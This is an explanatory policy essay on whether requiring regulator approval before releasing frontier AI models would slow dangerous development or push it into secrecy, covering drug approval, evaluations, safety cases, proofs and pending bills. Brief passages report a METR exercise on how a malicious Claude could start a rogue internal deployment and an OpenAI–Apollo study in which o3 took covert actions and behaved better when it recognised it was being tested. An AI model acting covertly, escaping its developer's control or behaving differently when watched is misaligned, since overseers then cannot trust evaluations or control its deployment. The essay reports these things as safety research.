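# Whether requiring regulator approval before AI systems are published would slow dangerous development or drive it into secrecy

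## What would developers need permission to do?

Under proposed rules for approval before release, a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) could publish a model only after a public authority agreed. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters usually take the idea from medicine. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence that it is safe and effective, and supporters want an "FDA for AI" to do the same for powerful models.

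Critics object that requiring approval would be costly, rely on vague standards and let foreign rivals gain ground. Some accept that the danger is real but argue that the rule would not address it, because companies and armed forces can build and use a powerful system without publishing it. A check at publication would then miss dangers in the technology itself, and it might give developers a reason to keep their work secret.

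The United States has no binding federal rule of this kind. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) notes that, under its terms, the order cannot be read as a licensing scheme, but the Cato Institute (2026) argues that the government may have created one in practice.

### The two arguments

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, made the case for approval in a late-2025 debate that Shapira hosted, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He wanted companies to show independent experts, with no money at stake, that a model's harms are small enough to accept. A company that could not make the case would have to come back when it could. In premises, the argument runs like this:

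1. A frontier model can do grave harm, some of it too large for any lawsuit to repair.
2. A developer profits from release, so its own judgement that a model is safe is not enough.
3. Independent experts can tell, from evidence that the developer supplies, whether a model is safe enough.
4. Most of the harm reaches the world through publication, so a check at that point comes in time. *The argument depends on this premise.*
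5. Therefore the law should forbid publication until a public authority agrees.

People dispute premise 3 as well, but even a perfect test of safety would be of little use if it came after the damage.

Steven Koonin, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, supplies most of the material for the reply. He thinks safety tests at release are unlikely to work. Training a model, he argues, leaves no trace that an outsider could tell apart from ordinary computing, and governments with closed research programmes could sign up to limits and ignore them. His target is wider than approval before release, since he doubts that anyone can restrain AI development worldwide. Narrowed to the rule at issue, the reply is:

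1. A rule about publication binds a developer only when it publishes.
2. Companies and armed forces would go on building systems that they could not publish, where regulators could not see them. *The reply depends on this premise.*
3. An unpublished system can still do grave harm.
4. Therefore approval before release leaves much of the danger in place and makes it harder to see.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, states premise 3 briefly and directly in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It lists theft of the model, misuse by the developer's own staff, and systems that pursue goals nobody intended, all of which can happen before release. Premise 2 is much harder to establish because it is a forecast of how companies and governments would behave under a law that does not yet exist.

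The two conclusions are partly compatible. METR calls testing before release probably necessary and objects only to treating it as sufficient. Someone could accept that a publication rule would miss a lot and still want one. To justify rejecting the rule outright, critics would have to show that it would make matters worse because developers who would otherwise have published, and so come under public scrutiny, would keep building without publishing.

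### From training to general release

Developers create a frontier model through a training run, in which specialised chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well. Lawmakers often use the amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, to decide which models a rule covers. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model, so the risk of theft begins at this point, before any customer has seen the model.

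Evaluation follows training or overlaps with it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. Developers can use the results in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. METR complained in 2025 that many companies' safety policies timed these tests to the public launch. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely, if not earlier.

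That use by staff is called internal deployment. The developer puts its own model to work inside the company, perhaps writing software or running experiments for the next model, whether or not it ever publishes the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and thought it likely that companies would use a growing number of them only internally, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. They also acknowledged that outsiders know very little about how companies use such systems. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow, claims that internal use often starts months before public release. Some outside scrutiny does occur at this stage. METR placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks to imagine being a malicious version of Anthropic's model,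 Claude, and work out how to start a rogue deployment within the company. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin presents the exercise as part of an effort to measure models while they are still secret.

After internal use, a developer may give the model to a few partners, such as outside testers or selected customers. A statute would have to settle whether this counts as publication. In the ordinary sense it does, since people outside the company have access. But if the law required approval at this point, outside testers could not examine the model until it was approved, and the regulator would want their findings before deciding. If the law exempted partners altogether, a developer could sell to a few large customers indefinitely without applying.

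A publication rule applies to general release, which is the last stage, and, depending on how the rule is drafted, to partner access. Training, evaluation and internal deployment all happen earlier, so developers would not need permission for them under such a rule.

Whether developers would need permission to use a model internally depends largely on how the law is worded, and existing laws are less clear than one might expect. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some expressly included internal use. Where the wording is ambiguous, courts could still read it more narrowly. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act, the most prominent of these laws, covers internal use. Other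 measures require developers to report to a regulator but not to wait for an answer before going ahead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models among the rules that require periodic reports.

"Secrecy" can mean two things in this dispute. Withholding is lawfully keeping a finished model unpublished, which any company may do under a rule that covers only publication. Concealment is hiding work that the law requires a developer to report or submit.

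### Service, weights and method

"Publishing" an AI system can mean offering it as a service, releasing its weights, or publishing the research method behind it. Most discussion concerns the model and how much access outsiders get. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Research papers do not fit on that scale, because a developer can publish either the method or the model without the other.

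A model offered as a service stays on computers that the developer controls. Users type into an application, as with the image generator Midjourney, or connect their own software through a programming interface, as with Claude. Some developers also let customers adjust a model; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The developer can watch how people use the model, enforce conditions and cut off access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls these powers structured access. Because the developer can cut off access, a service is largely reversible, though doing so does not undo harm that users have already done. Rivals learn what the model can do and can study its answers or train their own models on them, but they do not get the weights.

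Switching off a service does not remove all the risk created by training the model. METR notes in a footnote that withdrawing a model from the public ends misuse by outside customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks of that use, but the weights still exist and someone may steal them. In that respect, training is harder to reverse than a public launch of the service.

Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once a developer puts weights online, people can copy them in seconds, and the developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off. Rivals can modify the model and build on it, though they often don't get the training code or data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) stresses that the benefits and risks depend on exactly which components the developer makes public.

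A published method is just as hard to withdraw as published weights. Rivals still need chips, data and skilled people to use it, but they can apply it to every later model, whereas a particular set of weights soon falls behind the frontier. Koonin mentions the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the scaling laws that predict how capability grows with size and computing power. Both are published openly, and researchers in almost every country work with them.

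If a regulator approves a service by mistake, it can order the developer to shut the service down. It can do little about model weights once people have downloaded them, so the case for requiring approval before release is stronger for weights. With a research paper, the regulator may have no finished model to test and would have to guess what other people will build.

### How a drug gets approval

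Supporters cite drug approval as the model, and that process starts long before a drug goes on sale. A company first studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals to answer basic safety questions. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study, estimates that this work takes three to six years.

Before testing the drug on people, the company must then file an Investigational New Drug application. The FDA's *Step 3* lists its contents as animal data, manufacturing information, trial plans, and data from any earlier human use. The company also commits not to begin clinical studies until the application is in effect, and to have an ethics board review them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or stop the study. Until then, no investigator may give the drug to a human subject.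 The company can therefore receive permission without a reply from the FDA, and holds are rare.

Trials then run in phases, for which the FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: dose and side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: early evidence of benefit, more safety data | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
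| 3: benefit and rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, those rates imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get past Phase 3. During the trials, the company must tell the FDA about serious side effects and new trial plans.

A company whose drug gets through clinical trials can apply to market it, normally with adequate data from two large controlled trials. The application must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. Its staff then examine the research and proposed labelling, inspect the factory, and either approve the drug or send a letter declining to approve it in its present form. Review takes six to twelve months, according to the case study. The FDA continues to supervise the drug after it goes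 on sale, because trials cannot reveal all of its effects. The maker must send the FDA periodic safety updates, and Phase 4 studies may follow several thousand patients.

A drug maker needs permission before the first human trial and again before selling the drug. The first permission typically comes six or seven years before the marketing application. An AI rule modeled on drug approval but covering only publication would leave out that earlier permission. A closer copy would at least specify what a developer must show before its own staff use a new model, though how well drugs and AI models compare is a separate question.

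Tegmark's proposals also apply at different stages. At one point in the debate he asked for a safety demonstration "before we launch it". At another he said nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be controlled. He cited nuclear reactors, whose designers must show that a meltdown is very unlikely before construction starts. Dean Ball, his opponent and a former White House adviser on AI, replied that researchers cannot learn whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. This is a serious objection to a rule about construction, but a much weaker one to a rule about internal deployment or publication, because by then the developer has a model to test.

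## Why demand proof of safety first, and what could count as proof?

When a developer finishes a frontier model, the evidence about its dangers will often be inconclusive, so the burden of proof often decides whether the model can be released. Ordinarily, a government that wants a product off the market has to show that it is dangerous, and the seller can keep selling it while the evidence is unclear. If models need approval before release, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, and the model stays unpublished until then. The two rules give the same result for models that are clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

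Bills now before the US Congress differ on who bears the burden of proof. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she has since revised, would let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the cabinet secretary who issued the order would have to justify it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Under a licensing bill, the developer would have to make its case first, and the model would stay unpublished in the meantime.

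### Reasons for putting the burden on developers

The developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It chose the training data, has the results of the tests that went badly, and can run new tests whenever it likes. If a regulator had to prove that the model was dangerous, it would need to get this information from a company with no reason to help. Developers would also benefit from not running tests that might reveal danger, because they would have no bad results to hand over. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, a missing test counts against it.

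A developer might know more than the regulator, answer every question honestly, and still be unable to say whether its model is safe. Nat Purser works on US policy at an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers. In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, she says that models are getting harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, and that it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

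A second reason is that outsiders bear much of the harm. Suppose a release would earn the developer $100 million and carries a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the profit. But if the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill is only $50 million, even if the courts work perfectly, so it still expects to profit from the release. Liability law can narrow the gap between the damage and what the company pays, but cannot close it when the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

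The numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits to users. If users gained $600 million from the same model, releasing it would be worth the risk to society as a whole. So the argument shows that a developer's willingness to release a model is poor evidence that release is a good idea, not that developers always release too much. This weaker claim is still enough to justify a second opinion.

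Supporters also expect the rule to increase spending on safety work. A developer loses sales each week it waits for approval, so it has a reason to fund whatever will shorten the wait. How much this improves safety depends on what evidence the regulator accepts, because developers will fund the work that produces that evidence. If the regulator relies on a poor test, developers will get very good at passing it without necessarily making their systems safer.

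Competition strengthens the case for a binding rule. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told a technology summit in October 2026 that there was "too much profit motive" and too much of a collective action problem for self-policing to work. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he thinks companies that put safety first risk falling behind, so voluntary restraint is hard to keep up. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but they could still fall behind foreign rivals that it doesn't cover.

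The main drawback of putting the burden of proof on developers is that it also holds back models that are in fact safe. A regulator that approves a harmful model will face hearings and bad press, but one that delays a useful model will hear few complaints, because most of the people it would have helped will never know. Critics of drug regulation have long argued that this makes regulators too cautious, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI regulators to be different.

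### Who has argued for it

Three witnesses addressed the idea before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment, followed by an agency that could recall products after release. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed independent audits and an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed with both and argued for rules on particular uses of AI.

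A leading company has an interest in a licence that newcomers would struggle to get, as people pointed out to Altman at the time. That is a reason to examine a licence's design closely, including its fees and the size of model it covers. But that interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Marcus, who had no frontier model to protect, reached much the same conclusion.

Altman has more recently called for developers to demonstrate safety at an earlier point. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progress goes beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. One reason they gave, in the same passage quoted in *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), is that more careful companies lose ground to competitors without shared standards. They did not define "sufficient" in the passage or say who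 would decide.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved further. In 2025 he urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under that requirement, a developer could release a system whatever the tests found. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued for making developers answer for safety in advance. He followed it with an outline for legislation at the end of November.

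That outline, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), combines independent safety testing, backed by government authority to block models judged unsafe, with safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models. A power to block can leave the government with the burden of finding the fault, whereas a threshold requires the company to show that it has met the standard. Amodei rejects a pause or a ban, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

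Some politicians would demand far more than a safety test. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a framework in October 2026 that would make AI companies obtain a public charter, with reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release and would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities. Company executives would also sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. This is a simple way to make use of a company's private knowledge, because an executive who has seen a bad test result would hesitate to sign. The framework has not been introduced as a bill and does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

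### Two bills that would require review

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. His press release, which Targeted News Service carried, presents it as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a full licensing regime in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations and developers could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also leave stronger state laws in place.

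MONITOR, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on independent verification organisations rather than the government to do the testing. A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would use government evaluators, and its tests would also cover models used inside the company. Outside organisations may find it easier than a government department to hire people who can test a frontier model. Whether they are independent depends on who chooses and pays them. A verifier that needs repeat business from four or five developers would fall well short of what Tegmark wanted, which was judges with no money at stake.

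In September, Schiff had already praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies who could evaluate and report risks, and said that legislation was necessary to bind every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Such monitors would reduce the developer's advantage in information. They would not by themselves shift the burden of proof, because a company could still release a model that nobody had shown to be safe.

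The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, provides for a 30-day review before release, with a possible extension. The FDA, by comparison, takes six to twelve months to review a marketing application. In 30 days, evaluators could rerun automated tests and question the developer about its own results, but they could not do much slow work. METR's three-week exercise inside Anthropic, for example, would have taken up most of the period.

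The effect of any fixed review period depends heavily on what happens if the government misses the deadline. If the model must stay unpublished, an understaffed agency can block a release by doing nothing. If the developer may go ahead, a model can be released without a finished review, and the burden of proof moves back to the government. Drug law uses both defaults. A human trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond by the deadline, but a drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it.

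The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would allow release by default. Developers would have to submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could ship if the tests were unfinished at the deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A developer might therefore avoid full testing by submitting its model when CAISI was busy.

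An earlier, stricter bill would have made testing by the Energy Department compulsory, banned the deployment of models that had not gone through the programme, and imposed fines of at least $1 million a day, Biometric Update reported. A company whose model earns several million dollars a day might pay a fine of that size and keep deploying it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day and made wilful violations criminal, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

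None of these is law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but WPXI reports that there is no consensus on which ideas a final bill would include, and President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### What an evaluation can establish

All of these proposals need some way to tell whether a model is safe enough. The most developed is evaluation, which can show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as writing working attack software, but not that it lacks one. If testers fail to get a model to write such software, they have shown only that their methods did not work in the time they had. Someone with better tools might succeed, and a user who can retrain an open-weight model has options that the testers may never have tried.

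Even thousands of clean trials can't rule out frequent failures once a system is widely used. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no dangerous behaviour. If the true rate of that behaviour is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After ten thousand clean trials, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day in a system used a million times a day.

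Three hundred spelling mistakes a day would not matter, but even one failure that could kill thousands of people is too many, and testers cannot feasibly run enough trials to rule one out just by counting failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. That assumption is false for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the inputs that testers missed, so the bound is too optimistic there.

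Safety tests can also be weaker proof when a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, but it is hard to measure how much, because that requires a test the model doesn't recognise.

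Evaluations are still the evidence regulators can get soonest. They are good at catching known dangers, and a bad result is a strong reason to refuse approval. A good result needs to come with an argument for why the testers would have found a danger if there were one.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Britain required safety cases for offshore installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator states a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can challenge any step.

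For a frontier model the top claim might be that releasing it as a service will not give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer could support this by arguing that:

- the tests cover the steps that a novice finds hardest;
- the testers got close to the best performance the model can give;
- the safeguards stop most dangerous requests, including disguised ones;
- the developer would notice and cut off a user who got past them.

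If the developer publishes the weights instead, the last two claims fail, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can revoke their access. The whole case would then depend on the model's inability to help. One advantage of this format over a table of test scores is that it ties the evidence to a particular form of release.

It also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If the argument needs all four claims, each has a 95% chance of being true, and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%. A developer can do better with claims that back each other up, so that the argument still holds if one fails. Safeguards and monitoring could work like this, as long as the same trick doesn't defeat both.

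Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), sort arguments that an AI system is safe by what they rely on. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model will behave well even though it could do harm. For systems more capable than their overseers, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust. The first argument is the easiest to support, but developers can no longer make it as models improve. The arguments that replace it are harder to test, because showing that a model won't do harm it is capable of doing requires some knowledge of how it will behave in situations nobody has tried.

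A safety case cannot establish that its own assumptions are true. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had done a poor job and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company with a launch date has at least as strong a reason to assume its system is safe. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who is able and willing to reject it, which again depends on staffing and independence.

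In 2026, the method for making safety cases for frontier AI is still being developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) covers the training run, which comes before the release decision that most bills target. Developers can write safety cases now, but there is no agreed standard for how strong one must be, and agreeing on one can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology offers a comparison from cybersecurity, where four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report.

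### What a mathematical proof would prove

Some researchers want more than an argument that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark, sets out the most ambitious proposal, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect things outside it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof might show, for example, that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below some small number *ε*.

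Such a proof would avoid the main weakness of testing because it would cover every input that the world model describes, including those no tester thought of. An attacker could not get around it with any input within those bounds. A regulator could check the proof by machine without having to trust the developer.

But the guarantee can fail if the world model leaves out something that matters, so the chance of harm is at most *ε* plus the chance of such an omission. Suppose a proof puts *ε* at one in a million, but the world model has a 1% chance of omitting an important route to harm. The chance of harm is then at most about 1%, and making *ε* ten times smaller would barely change that limit.

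Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give guarantees about systems of symbols, not about the world. To prove that an AI system will not help to harm people, one would need an accurate mathematical model of the things it might affect, such as human bodies, and precise measurements of their starting state, and nobody has either. Supporters of such proofs can reply that an incomplete model is enough if it treats anything uncertain as dangerous. That works for a system with a narrow job, but for a general-purpose assistant it would probably rule out nearly everything the assistant is for.

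Scale is a problem too. The best-known success in proving real software correct is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified in 2009. It has under 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 200,000. Programmers had written the code to a design, so the researchers could say what each part ought to do. A frontier model's behaviour comes from numbers set in training, and nobody decided what each number should do. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion of them, according to Phillips.

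Nobody has proved that a frontier model is safe in any broad sense, and no bill could sensibly require such proof in 2026. A regulator could still require proofs about smaller components, such as the software that isolates a model during testing or controls access to its weights. This is ordinary software, and people can specify what it should do. AI systems that are good at mathematics may make such proofs easier to produce, but people will still have to decide which outcomes the specification should forbid, which is partly a political question.

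### Where drug-style approval fits AI, and where it doesn't

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with medicine in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government grants a licence based at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. They conclude, for four reasons, that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly.

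An AI product is hard to define. A pill has the same contents in every packet, and a company that changes the formula needs new approval. A developer may alter a model every few weeks, change the instructions it runs under, or connect it to new tools. The regulator will get more applications than it can handle if every change needs approval, but if no changes do, people may use a version that differs a lot from the one it tested. Jayapal's term "AI company" presents the same problem because it is undefined.

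The harms are also more deeply uncertain than the side effects of drugs. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from situations in which nobody can state the odds. Before a drug trial, researchers may not know how many patients will suffer liver damage, but they know to check the liver. Nobody has a full list of what to check in a frontier model. This is the strongest of the four objections to the FDA comparison, because a trial can measure only what its designers thought to measure.

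Their third reason is that harm may spread from one person or system to others. A drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, and that patient can weigh the risk against the benefit. But somebody who suffers a cyberattack may never have used the model that carried it out. This makes testing harder and counts against copying the drug trial, since a trial on willing users won't reveal harm to strangers. It also strengthens the case for outside approval, because the strangers had no say.

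Often one company trains an AI model, another adapts it, and a third sells a product built on it. A licence for the first company may not cover the decision that causes the harm. This matters most for open-weight models, which outsiders can adapt without telling anyone.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect that regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other forms of AI regulation and improving testing methods. That suggests starting with reporting rules and compulsory evaluations, so that a regulator gains experience before it has to approve or reject anything. Approval would be most workable for a fixed model and a danger that experts can name in advance, such as help with biological weapons, and least workable if the regulator had to certify a constantly changing product as safe in general.

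The objection to going slowly is that models may advance in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A long period of regulatory learning before approval would raise the same problem.

### Does a demand for proof amount to a ban?

A rule that required developers to prove safety with mathematical certainty, or to show that a model had no chance of causing serious harm, would prohibit every frontier model. Opponents of approval are right about this, and supporters who talk loosely of proving safety invite the objection.

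Some legislators want a ban instead of an approval rule. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. No evidence of safety would exempt a superintelligent system from the permanent prohibition, whereas an approval rule would let a developer publish a system if it could show the regulator that the system was safe.

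Whether developers could actually get approval depends on the standard, and regulators in other fields accept much less than proof. The FDA approves drugs even though, by the rule of three, a trial with 3,000 people could easily miss a fatal side effect that strikes one patient in 2,000. Aviation regulators accept some risk of catastrophic failure if the designer shows that each such failure is extremely improbable, which conventionally means about one in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators likewise work with estimated frequencies of severe accidents and do not expect them to be zero.

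That answers the literal objection, but it does less to answer the practical one that AI developers usually can't calculate the odds of failure as aircraft designers can. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and they can combine those rates into an estimate for the whole machine. No comparable records exist for a model attacking a computer network without being told to. A regulator that insisted on odds of one in a billion would in effect ban AI systems, because developers have no method that could support such a figure. If it accepted any well-written document instead, it would be helping the company justify a decision already made.

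A regulator could avoid both by asking for evidence in proportion to the danger and to how easily a mistake can be undone. A modest improvement on a model already in wide use might need only a comparison with the existing model. A model with a new and dangerous ability would need a full safety case. For a hosted service, the regulator could grant provisional approval, limit the number of users and withdraw permission if problems appeared. Open weights can't be recalled once they are published, so a developer that wanted to publish them would have to make the full safety case first, and might not be able to do so for the most capable models.

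## Would waiting for approval slow the building of more capable systems?

A review lasting a few weeks would probably slow frontier development very little. A long review, or a real chance of refusal, could slow it more, because developers rely on revenue from released models to fund the next ones. A rule that covers only publication lets a developer keep training while it waits, so the rule could slow development only indirectly, by affecting the developer's income, what it learns from users and what its rivals learn from it. Some of these effects could speed development up.

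A developer has a new capability before the public does. Waiting for approval delays public access by definition, but whether it delays the developer in building the capability is much less certain.

### Sales and investors

Developers pay for training runs with sales revenue and investors' money, and their sales are now large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. In late September, the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion for OpenAI. Reports in mid-August had put OpenAI's figure just over $40 billion, and such a large jump in six weeks is a reason for caution. Neither company's figure comes from audited accounts. Companies also calculate annual recurring revenue by scaling up recent sales to a full year, so it can differ a lot from what they actually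 receive.

Nearly all of this money comes from released models. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $5.4 billion a month. Waiting a month to release a new model would cost it far less than that, because customers would keep paying for the old one. It would lose only the extra income from the new model and the income from any customers who left for a rival. A developer that orders chips a year or more ahead is unlikely to cancel those orders over a loss of that size.

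A long delay hurts sales more than a short one because models go out of date quickly. If a model would sell for only six months before a newer one replaced it, a six-month review would leave no time to sell it and have the same effect on sales as a refusal. The developer would then have to fund its next model by selling one that rivals may have overtaken.

Freed-up chips would partly offset any slowdown. Developers use specialised chips both to serve customers and to do research, so a model that nobody outside the company can use leaves some chips free for training. For a few months, this could bring the next model forward. Over several years the lost income should matter more, because the developer has to keep buying chips. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), which concerns drug makers facing lower prices, gives the standard expectation from economics that lower revenue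 "eventually" reduces the development of new products. AI developers may reach a dangerous capability before that happens.

A short, predictable delay should hardly affect what investors will pay for shares in a developer, because they look further ahead than the next quarter's sales. They would worry more about refusals. If investors thought a regulator might refuse half of all frontier models, they would invest less or ask for a higher return, and the developer would have less to spend on training even before the regulator had refused anything. A refusal over one fixable fault might do little harm to the share price, but one that seemed to apply to every model of that size would lower the expected income from all the model's successors.

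Requiring approval could also make the largest developers more attractive to investors by keeping competitors out. Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms as American regulation made it more expensive and risky. If something similar happened in AI, total investment might fall while the leading companies found it easier to raise money.

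### Learning from users

Watching people use a model helps its developer build a better successor. Users find failures that testers missed and try tasks nobody had planned for, and their corrections and choices can become training data.

A delay of a few weeks would only slightly postpone what the developer learns from use of the model outside the company, and it would still be learning from the previous model in the meantime. A delay of many months could leave the developer training a successor without knowing how the current model performs outside the company. If the regulator refused approval, the developer would never find out, unless the regulator allowed access for a limited group of users.

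The developer's own staff can make up for part of the loss. Programmers inside an AI company use a model much as programmers elsewhere do, so the company can still learn how to make it better at writing software. It would learn less about how to improve the model for doctors or accountants. A publication rule would therefore tend to hold back commercial uses more than the model skills that developers need for their own research, which are among the skills that worry safety researchers most.

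A long review would also delay the discovery of rare failures that only wide use reveals, while training continued.

### What rivals copy

Publication also helps competitors, who can learn from a hosted model and build directly on open weights. The only clear way a short delay in publication slows anyone is by postponing this help to developers who trail the leader.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the effects of sharing AI research, code and other information in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term but found the longer-term effects complex. A central concern was that openness could intensify a race in which competitors accept greater risks to be first. By that reasoning, holding back releases might slow the leader as well as its rivals, since the leader would have less reason to hurry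 if they were falling behind.

Whether waiting for approval would slow the building of more capable systems depends on whether the leading company knows its rivals are behind. If several companies have finished models waiting for approval, none of them can see how good the others' models are. A company that assumed its rivals were ahead might hurry more than it would if their models were on sale.

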